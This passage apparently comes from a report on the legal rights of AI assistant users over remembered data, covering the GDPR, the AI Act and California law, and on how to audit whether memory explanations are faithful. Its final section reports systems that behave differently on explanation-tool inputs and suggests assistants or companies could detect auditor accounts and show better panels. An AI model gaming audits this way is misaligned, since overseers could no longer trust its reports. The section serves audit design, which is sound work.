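| Explanation of an automated decision (Article 15(1)(h)) | Which data the system used, and how | Yes, but a restaurant list is not such a decision |

### Access, correction and deletion

The right of access covers everything the company holds about the user, whether or not a memory page displays it. In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the copy a person receives must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly. A memory summary that may omit details, like ChatGPT's, would not meet this requirement on its own.

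Users may also be able to find out when an assistant retrieved a memory. In another 2023 case, a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S asked about staff who had looked at his records. The CJEU held that he was entitled to know when and for what purposes they had looked, but not normally to know their names. If the same reasoning applies to automatic searches, a user could ask when and why the assistant looked up the diagnosis, and the company could answer from a retrieval log. But a court might treat an assistant's routine searches differently from a bank employee opening a file.

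Article 15 also entitles people to any available information about the source of data that the company did not collect from them. The CJEU noted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that data that a controller generates itself fall under the GDPR's rules for data not obtained from the person concerned. A diagnosis that the assistant inferred from a request for recipes is arguably such data, so the user could ask what the inference was based on.

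The right to rectification depends on whether the stored information is true. If a doctor has since ruled out coeliac disease, the user can have the stored diagnosis corrected even if it never affected an answer. A note that the user once asked for gluten-free recipes would not need correcting, because it is still an accurate record of the conversation.

Users can have their data erased only on one of the grounds in Article 17, such as having withdrawn the consent that the company relied on, and there are exceptions. The company then has to find every copy, including those in old chats, summaries and search indexes. A list that includes ordinary restaurants again would not prove that the company had found them all.

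The GDPR gives a company up to a month to tell a person what it has done about their request, and longer if the request is complex. ChatGPT and other assistants repeated planted facts 48 hours after researchers deleted them, but that alone does not establish a breach.

### Using the diagnosis for something else

Under the purpose limitation rule, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and not later process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. KC and colleagues give the example of a user who shares medical information to get health advice and an assistant that later uses it to draft an email to the user's colleague. They argue that systems should track the setting in which a user shared information, and not retrieve it just because it resembles the new request.

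Whether a dinner recommendation is a compatible use of the diagnosis depends partly on what the company told the user. If the company said it would use memories to personalise all later answers, the recommendation fits that purpose, though a regulator could object that the purpose is not specific enough. To settle this, an investigator would need to know where the memory came from and when the system retrieved it. If the later use was incompatible, putting the diagnosis into the context could be a breach even if it did not affect the answer.

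The diagnosis is also health data, one of the special categories that a company may process only under an exception, such as the user's explicit consent. The recipe chat is less clearly health data, since many people avoid gluten without having coeliac disease. The CJEU has read the category broadly. In 2024 it held in *Lindenapotheke* that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data, even if the medicines are only probably for the customer. KC and colleagues also point out that an inference can fall into a special category if it indirectly reveals someone's health. So if the assistant reads the recipe chat and saves "the user has coeliac disease", that note is probably health data even if the chat was not.

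### The right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision.

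Article 15(1)(h) gives people affected by these decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes how legal scholars argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the introductory text and is not binding on its own.

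The CJEU settled much of the argument on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The agency gave her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her nothing more, and the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling.

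CK went back to court, where the judges found signs that the explanation was also false. The information she had received suggested her credit was very good, but the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month. If it was false, the explanation was unfaithful, however clearly it was written.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company has to describe these so that she can understand which of her personal data it used in the decision. It also has to explain any difference between the actual result and the one it gave her. Because of the word "actually", a plausible reason written after an AI system's decision would not meet this standard unless it matched what the system had done.

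The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that answered a request with the model's weights or millions of activations would therefore fail, even if the numbers were accurate. The company still has to try to explain the system, even if it is complicated and hard to explain.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the result. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's proposal. It suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

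That suggestion suits a credit score, but it could mislead people when an AI system's memories overlap. A company could truthfully say that removing the diagnosis would have changed nothing, even if the system had used it. One such comparison might not be enough, because the company would still have to explain which data it had used.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which compares several legal systems, concludes that the EU's right to an explanation now has real content, while India has no equivalent.

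### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could withhold further information to protect trade secrets, and Austrian law generally excluded access that would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see.

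An AI company could therefore not refuse every request on the grounds that its model or retrieval system is secret. The procedure also offers some protection against false explanations, because an authority or court can examine material that the person never sees. The referring court had worried that companies could give incorrect information if nobody could check it. But the authority or court would still need someone who could tell from the logs and test results whether the explanation was right.

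### Why most chatbot answers are not covered

The restaurant list has no legal effect. A bad recommendation could make someone with coeliac disease ill, but the user still decides where to eat. Article 22 is aimed at decisions such as the automatic refusal of a loan or a job application. The user therefore has no clear right under Article 15(1)(h) to learn why every restaurant was gluten-free. The provision requires an explanation "at least in those cases", which leaves room for a wider duty, but the CJEU's ruling does not establish one.

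*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* cites this limited scope as one reason many scholars doubt that the right will be effective. It contrasts the GDPR with Convention 108, a Council of Europe data protection treaty. Its modernised text gives people a right to know the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them, even if the effect is not significant. That right could cover a restaurant list, but the text takes effect only once enough countries have ratified it.

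An AI system's output can count as a decision if someone else relies on it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU held in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. An AI system that remembers conversations with tenants and rates the tenants for landlords could fall under the same rule if the landlords simply follow its ratings.

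In such a case, whether the system had relied on a memory would matter legally. Article 22(4) prohibits *basing* automated decisions on special categories of data unless suitable safeguards are in place and either the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. If the rating system had retrieved a tenant's diagnosis, a log would prove that it had processed health data, but not that it had based the rating on that data. An investigator would need evidence that the diagnosis influenced the rating, such as the results of removal tests.

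KC and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a cancer survivor, X, has a legal right not to tell an insurer about a past diagnosis. X tells a chatbot about fearing that the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot draws on its memory and drafts answers that never mention cancer but refer to regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates X as a higher risk.

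If the rating leads automatically to a refusal or a much higher price, the insurer would probably owe X an explanation. It could correctly say that the hospital visits and the career break raised the rating. But X also needs to know why those details were in the form, which the insurer cannot know. The chatbot company could find out, but drafting a form is probably not an automated decision under Article 22, so X might have to rely on the right of access. This hypothetical case shows that an explanation can be faithful about one system and still omit the memory that caused the problem.

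### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a European Commission page with the amended text, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

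Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. However, it applies only to systems listed in Annex III. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, names education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration among the areas covered. Critical infrastructure is also on the list, but Article 86 excludes it. A system that assesses applicants for health insurance would be on the list, but an assistant that recommends restaurants is not.

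Article 86 does not expressly require the organisation to say which personal data the system used. An employer might explain that an AI system ranked the applicants and that a manager rejected those with low scores, without mentioning a remembered detail that lowered one person's score. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 should be read to require explanations to include the specific data used and how they led to the outcome. It relies on the CJEU's reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. That judgment interprets the GDPR, so a court would still have to decide whether to apply its reasoning to the AI Act.

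Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that a person who can get an explanation under the GDPR has to use the GDPR.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. This is confusing because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for classifying and regulating Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that provisions the amendment did not postpone keep their original dates.

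Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply yet. Under the transitional rules, the Act generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Read literally, these rules leave few people, if any, able to rely on Article 86 in December 2026.

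The AI Act's main rule for ordinary chatbots, in force since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It does not require companies to explain individual answers.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The existing GDPR still applies because the EU has not yet adopted the part of the Digital Omnibus that would amend it. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will start only once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

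The Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse excessive requests for access. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A user who repeatedly asks which memories an assistant retrieved would not fit this example unless their only aim was to cause harm.

Another proposal would change the legal basis for using personal data in AI. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, drawing on the privacy group noyb, says that companies using or training AI would be presumed to have a legitimate interest that overrides the individual's, so they would not need consent. People could still object in specific cases. The change could weaken a user's argument that an assistant had no legal basis for using an old chat, but it would not remove the user's right to see what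 data the company holds.

The Paypers says the Council would narrow the definition of personal data, while Lewis Silkin says the definition would stay the same, with a new article on when data stored under a pseudonym count as personal. Both could be describing the same text, since the new article could limit what the unchanged definition covers. Memories linked to a named account would probably remain personal data for the company that runs the account.

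### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to know what personal information a business has collected about them, to correct it and to have it deleted. They can also limit some uses of sensitive information, including health information. Personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them itself.

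The right to deletion is narrower because it covers only information that the business collected from the consumer. A Californian who told an assistant about a diagnosis could ask the company to delete it. If the assistant had inferred the diagnosis from recipe requests, the right to deletion might not apply, but the user could still ask to see the inference and have it corrected if it was wrong. The GDPR's right to erasure does not distinguish between information collected from a person and information inferred about them.

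California's privacy agency has also adopted rules on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. A consumer can ask how the technology processed their personal information to produce its output, and how the business used that output in the decision.

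This is close to what the CJEU required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and it would also leave out the restaurant list. But California lets a business omit trade secrets from its explanation, while an EU company has to submit the disputed information to an authority or court.

### Personal data in the weights

Lawyers disagree about whether these rights apply to a model's weights. The invented Ellen Marsh, whose address a chatbot learned in training, may be able to demand access to her personal data or their erasure if the weights contain them. KC and colleagues think it is unclear how a company could fully comply without a separate record to delete. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error.

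The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous (Opinion 28/2024). A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract training data about individuals directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The Board's threshold is that both likelihoods must be "insignificant". Authorities have to assess each model separately and consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

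These tests depend on what people can get out of a model, so Marsh would not have to find the page it learned her address from or the layer that stores it. If the model reliably gave her correct address in response to an ordinary question, that would be strong evidence that it was not anonymous. A refusal to answer would not prove that it was anonymous if fine-tuning could recover the address. Recovery is a more realistic threat for a model whose weights anyone can download than for one that users can reach only through an app.

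Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper in July 2024. It argued that a language model stores fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them, which contain no personal data. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people have no rights under the GDPR over the model itself. They still have rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs, and companies must still follow the GDPR when they train models on personal data.

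On the Hamburg view, a company could deal with Marsh's request by stopping the chatbot from giving her address, but on the EDPB's view, a filter that did this might not be enough if someone could get round it. The EDPB also says that authorities can order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully, though this is the most drastic of several measures.

The Hamburg argument is most convincing for a model that guesses a plausible address. It is much less convincing if the model consistently gives the right house number for one private person, because how the weights encode the number makes no difference to someone who can get it by asking. KC and colleagues take a middle position, treating memorisation as processing that needs a legal basis but considering the harm more serious once somebody can extract the information or use it in another setting.

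Later court rulings have not clearly resolved the dispute. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU held that the same pseudonymised data can be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic way to identify the people in it. The ruling does not help a company whose model links an address to Marsh's full name.

Two copyright judgments from November 2025 dealt more directly with whether a model stores its training data, but they reached different results. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the works it was trained on. Both were first-instance judgments about different models under different laws, and neither settles whether weights contain personal data under the GDPR.

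Since January 2025, California's privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This test resembles the EDPB's, but Marsh might still be unable to have her address deleted. The law excludes much publicly available information, and its right to deletion covers only information that a company collected from the person, which would not include an address the company found on a website.

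## What makes an explanation faithful enough to rely on

Privacy law specifies what an explanation must cover, but rarely how to check that it is accurate enough. How accurate it needs to be depends on what it claims and how much harm a mistake would do. A source panel that misses one in five relevant memories can still help a user find and correct an outdated fact, but it would be a poor basis for assuring someone that an assistant did not use their diagnosis.

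### Five tasks and the evidence they need

An explanation can leave out a memory that belongs in it (an omission) or name one that doesn't (a false inclusion). The table shows which mistake does more harm in each of five tasks. These judgments are inferences from the experiments and the legal rules, not a published standard.

| Task | Evidence needed | More harmful mistake | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|
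| Answering an access request | A search of every store, including summaries and indexes, plus the retrieval log | Omission | The memory page, or the assistant's own list of what it remembers |
| Showing that sensitive data was not used | Proof that neither the record nor anything derived from it reached the context | Omission | A panel, trace or denial that leaves the data out |
| Confirming deletion | A list of all copies, confirmation that each is gone, and a later attempt to recover the data | Omission | An empty memory page, or a changed answer |
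| Investigating a leak | Dated records from the memory's origin to the recipient, then a removal test | Omission at first, false inclusion later | A citation, or a log of the last step |
| Contesting a decision | Removal tests on single memories and on groups, checked against the log | Either | A general description of the system, or one "what if" comparison |

When a company answers an access request, wrongly including a record only gives the user a little more to read, unless the record belongs to someone else, in which case the company has disclosed another person's data. EDPS (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance for the EU's own institutions, says an organisation has to locate personal data before it can provide, correct or erase them. It adds that nobody can guarantee to extract everything a model's weights contain about a person. A company can therefore promise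 a complete search of its memory stores but not of its model, and it should say so in its reply.

A company can most easily prove the claim "We did not use your diagnosis" if the diagnosis never reached the model's context. A log showing that a filter blocked the user's health records would be good evidence. The company would also have to check summaries, search queries and inferences for the same information. A removal test, which reruns the request without the diagnosis, can support only the narrower claim that the diagnosis did not change the answer.

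When a company confirms deletion, missing a copy of the data is worse than listing one that doesn't exist, because a missed copy leaves the data in use, while a nonexistent one only wastes an engineer's time. *FORGETMENOT* found that assistants repeated facts that were no longer visible. For data in the weights, the EDPS distinguishes exact unlearning, which means retraining the model without the data, from approximate unlearning, which may leave some of the data's influence behind. Where neither is practical, it suggests filtering the output. A filter only blocks the data, so a company would mislead the user by calling this deletion.

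An investigator who wants to know how a diagnosis got into an email to the user's employer can start with a long list of possible sources, because missing the real one lets the leak continue. A wrong source on the list does more damage later, when the company is about to rewrite its software or blame a supplier.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, show how hard it is to find the source of a wrong answer. They recorded how information moved through four memory systems, then identified by hand the earliest decisive fault behind each of 160 wrong answers. Automatic methods identified the type of fault at most 54 percent of the time and the exact operation at most 46 percent, even though they were given the correct answer. Leaks may be even harder to trace, since every operation can work as designed and still send a true fact to the wrong person.

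In a contested decision, omissions and false inclusions both hurt the person affected. If a tenant loses a flat because of an automated rating, an omission can hide the grounds for an appeal, and a false inclusion can lead the tenant to use the appeal to dispute a record that made no difference.

### Planting memories with known effects

An auditor can measure omissions only by knowing what a correct explanation would contain. One way to find out is to plant the memories:

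1. Open an account for an invented person and add memories that should change certain answers, along with some that should not.
2. Run a removal test on each memory, and keep the memories whose effects are clear.
3. Record which memories the explanation lists for the original answers.
4. Compare that list with the results of the removals.

Before testing, the auditor has to decide whether the panel is meant to list every memory that contributed to the answer or only those without which the answer would have differed. Two interchangeable memories belong on the first list but not the second, because removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged. The auditor should therefore include such pairs in the planted set and remove the two memories together as well as separately.

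Recall and precision summarise the comparison. *Recall* is the share of answer-changing memories that the panel lists, and *precision* is the share of listed memories that changed answers. If 100 planted memories changed answers and the panel lists 80 of them, its recall is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 71 to 87 percent. If the panel also lists 40 memories that had no effect, its precision is 80 out of 120, or 67 percent.

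Either number is easy to improve if the other is allowed to get worse. A panel that lists every retrieved memory will leave none of them out, but if only one in ten changes an answer, the panel's precision is 10 percent.

A single accuracy figure can be misleading. Say a health memory shaped 50 of 1,000 answers. If the panel that shows users which memories were used lists that memory for 40 of the 50 and never lists it wrongly, it is right about 990 answers. The company could then advertise 99 percent accuracy, although the panel missed a fifth of the answers the memory shaped.

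### How many trials are enough

Finding no omissions doesn't prove that there are none. If the true omission rate is p, the chance of seeing no omissions in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

An auditor who finds no omissions in 300 trials can say that the omission rate is probably below 1 percent.

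| Trials, all without an omission | Upper limit on the omission rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One omission in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent. The auditor would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further omissions, to bring it back below 1 percent.

The calculation fails if the trials are not independent. Thirty questions on each of ten accounts make 300 trials, but if a fault affects whole accounts, the auditor has only ten independent trials. Finding no fault in ten accounts supports an upper limit of 26 percent on the share of accounts affected. The overall limit also may not hold for every kind of memory. If just 30 of the 300 trials involved health memories, with no failures, the limit for health memories is about 10 percent.

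Whether a 1 percent error rate is low enough depends on the task. It would be excellent for a panel that helps users tidy up old facts. But if a diagnosis shaped 100,000 answers, the same rate could leave 1,000 users wrongly assured that the diagnosis played no part.

### Predictions, rewording and logs

A faithful explanation should also predict what happens when someone removes a memory. If the assistant says that only the diagnosis ruled out ordinary restaurants, removing the diagnosis should bring them back into its recommendations. The auditor should write down such predictions before running the removals, and whoever produced the explanation should not have seen the results. The predictions also have to be more accurate than always guessing that nothing will change, since that guess may be right for most memories.

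This resembles a test that researchers use on image classifiers. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) describe deleting the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important and measuring how far the classifier's score falls. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others, though they don't necessarily endorse that assumption. Interchangeable memories clearly violate it, so the auditor also needs predictions for groups of memories.

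An easier check is to reword the question. "Where should I have dinner?" and "Can you suggest a restaurant for tonight?" should get the same explanation if the context and the relevant feature of the answer stay the same. As in a removal test, the auditor has to keep the retrieved memories fixed. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this kind of test better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it. An assistant that always attributed its answer to the recipe chat would pass, even if that chat had no effect on the answer.

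The auditor can then compare the explanation with the logs. Wang and colleagues sort the links in a record by how they were made. Software writes *instrumented* links as events happen, a person or model works out *inferred* links afterwards, and the agent itself reports *declared* links. A retrieval log is instrumented, and the result of a removal test is inferred. Citations, reasoning traces and self-explanations are declared, the kind Wang and colleagues rank weakest. They recommend scoring instrumented and inferred links separately, because anyone can repeat a check against a log, while an inferred link is a judgement.

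A log is not independent evidence if the company under investigation can edit it. A digital signature can help show that nobody altered the log later, but not that the log was complete in the first place. Completeness is hard to test because the missing events are not in the record. Wang and colleagues suggest running a reference system that records everything and comparing the ordinary log with it.

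### When nobody can know

Sometimes the only correct explanation is that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Phillips and colleagues include *knowledge limits* among their four principles, which means that a system should report when a question is outside its scope or when its confidence is too low to answer. In their example, a program finds a bird in a photograph but reports that the image is too blurry to identify the species.

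They apply the principle to a system's answers, but it suits explanations just as well. When two memories are interchangeable, the explanation "Either memory would have been enough, and we can't tell which one the assistant relied on" is true, though less satisfying than a single reason.

An auditor can test for this by mixing cases that the available evidence settles with cases it doesn't, such as when the log is missing or the system always retrieved two memories together. The score should penalize both unfounded answers and unnecessary refusals, because otherwise an assistant could get full marks by always replying "cannot be determined". In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on evaluating knowledge limits, so auditors would probably have to build these cases themselves.

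### What published criteria ask for

The best support for a flexible standard comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, who call for grading faithfulness by task or kind of input. A panel could then count as reliable for questions about food but not for questions about money. They also warn against scoring explanations by whether they match the right answer, because an explanation should account for both mistakes and correct answers. A memory audit should therefore include answers that the assistant got wrong. They leave the threshold to future research.

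Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision it explains and from whether people understand the explanation. They accept that a short explanation may be easier to follow but less complete. They allow different measures for different purposes and say there may be no universal measure.

The EDPS calls explainability a prerequisite for organisations that process personal data with AI. To achieve it, the guidance recommends documentation, statistical analysis of the system's output, and techniques such as SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Its section on explainability sets no minimum accuracy. SHAP would be risky as the only evidence in a contested decision, because a Shapley value doesn't show what would have happened without a particular memory.

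*Task 3* of the UK Information Commissioner's Office's guidance on explaining AI decisions comes closer to a practical test. It asks organisations to prioritise tools that give a "reliable, accurate and close approximation" of an opaque model's logic. Organisations must also tell the people affected that these tools don't fully explain the model. *Task 3* doesn't say how close the approximation has to be. It also asks for "plausible" accounts, which is sensible if the organisation has already tested them for accuracy but risky if it tests only for plausibility.

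The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) covers significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. An organisation must explain the particular outcome, and repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. For a loan, the explanation might include the data, the period they covered and the risk factors the system identified. The organisation should also be able to verify the result and produce an audit trail of the key decision points. Such a trail would help a tenant contest a rating, though it would not replace a removal test.

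This guidance was a consultation draft from March 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation closed on 29 May, and a statutory code that courts must take into account is not expected to take effect until 2027. Future guidance may go further for AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO questions whether one general explanation before an agent starts work is enough, since the agent's data sources can change on every run. Assistants with memory raise the same problem, because each question can retrieve different memories.

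The general principles come from published sources: grading faithfulness by task, testing it separately from plausibility, admitting what the explanation can't show, and keeping records that others can check. The match between the five tasks and their evidence is inferred, as is any specific limit, such as an omission rate of 1 percent.

### The cost of an audit

This would often be too expensive for companies to do for individual answers. Deng and colleagues' main method used about 1.9 million tokens and four minutes to diagnose one failure with GPT-5.4. A version that searched the record instead of following its links needed about 300,000 tokens and one minute. The records grew to tens of megabytes, and the researchers considered it prohibitively expensive to rerun everything that followed a faulty step.

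An audit of a panel needs only a sample of answers. For a memory that raises the chance of a gluten-free list from 10 to 90 percent, 20 answers with it and 20 without are plenty, so testing 300 such memories would take 12,000 answers. But many planted memories will have no clear effect. If only 15 percent worked, as with the planted errors in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the auditor would have to test 2,000 memories to find 300 that work, which would take 80,000 answers. Checking each memory with a few answers first would reduce that total by eliminating most of the failures early.

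A company with millions of users can afford that, though perhaps a small developer can't. The company would have to repeat the audit whenever it substantially changed the model or the retrieval system, and the repeats could easily cost more than the first round. The ICO's *Task 3* supports spending less where the stakes are low. A restaurant panel might need only an occasional sample, while a tenant who contests a rating should get removal tests on that rating.

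### The privacy cost of keeping records

The objection about privacy is harder to answer. A log detailed enough to reconstruct an answer can contain the diagnosis, the question, the text of connected emails and the model's reasoning. It creates another copy of this information, which thieves could steal and the user may later want to delete. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less, restricting access, encrypting records and limiting how long companies keep them. But they also warn that removing sensitive material from a log can remove what an auditor would need to check.

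Logging less text would partly protect users' privacy. An entry could show that memory 4821 reached the context without showing that the memory is a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues suggest that protecting only the structure of a record (its entries, links and order) may be enough to reveal deletions without exposing the contents. The entries would still be personal data if the company could connect them to a user, and an investigator would need the memory store to learn what they meant.

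Removal tests need the full text, because nobody can rerun an answer from a list of code numbers. But if the user deletes the diagnosis, the company should not keep a hidden copy in case someone asks about last month's restaurants. Instead, it could let users save the context of an answer they want to contest, and it could delete the rest on a short schedule. The company would then be unable to answer some later questions and would have to say so.

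Routine audits largely avoid this problem because they can use fictional users. An auditor can keep a fictional user's full medical history for as long as it is useful. Detailed records of real users are needed mainly for complaints and leaks, where the person affected has a reason to want the evidence.

### Behaviour under test

An assistant may treat invented people's accounts differently from real people's. A new account with 20 tidy memories is an easier test than one with hundreds of overlapping notes, old chats and connected inboxes. Planted facts also tend to be unusual, which makes them easier to trace but perhaps more likely to be given more weight by the model.

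A company could also cheat. Phillips and colleagues describe research in which a system decided real cases as usual but changed its decisions on the slightly altered inputs that explanation tools generate, so the tools described behaviour that real people would never encounter. Removing a memory also alters the input, so a dishonest company could try the same trick against an auditor. It could also recognise the auditor's accounts and show them more complete panels than other users see.

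Auditors can make test accounts harder to recognize by using accounts with months of history and not disclosing which ones they are. They can also repeat some tests on saved conversations from real users who consent. If recall is 95 percent on invented accounts and 70 percent on real ones, users need to know the 70 percent figure.

Even then, a result covers only the kind of use that the auditor sampled. For example, 300 trials without a failure could support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent for questions about food, on accounts with up to 50 memories. They would provide very little evidence about an assistant that searches ten years of someone's email before it fills in their insurance form.
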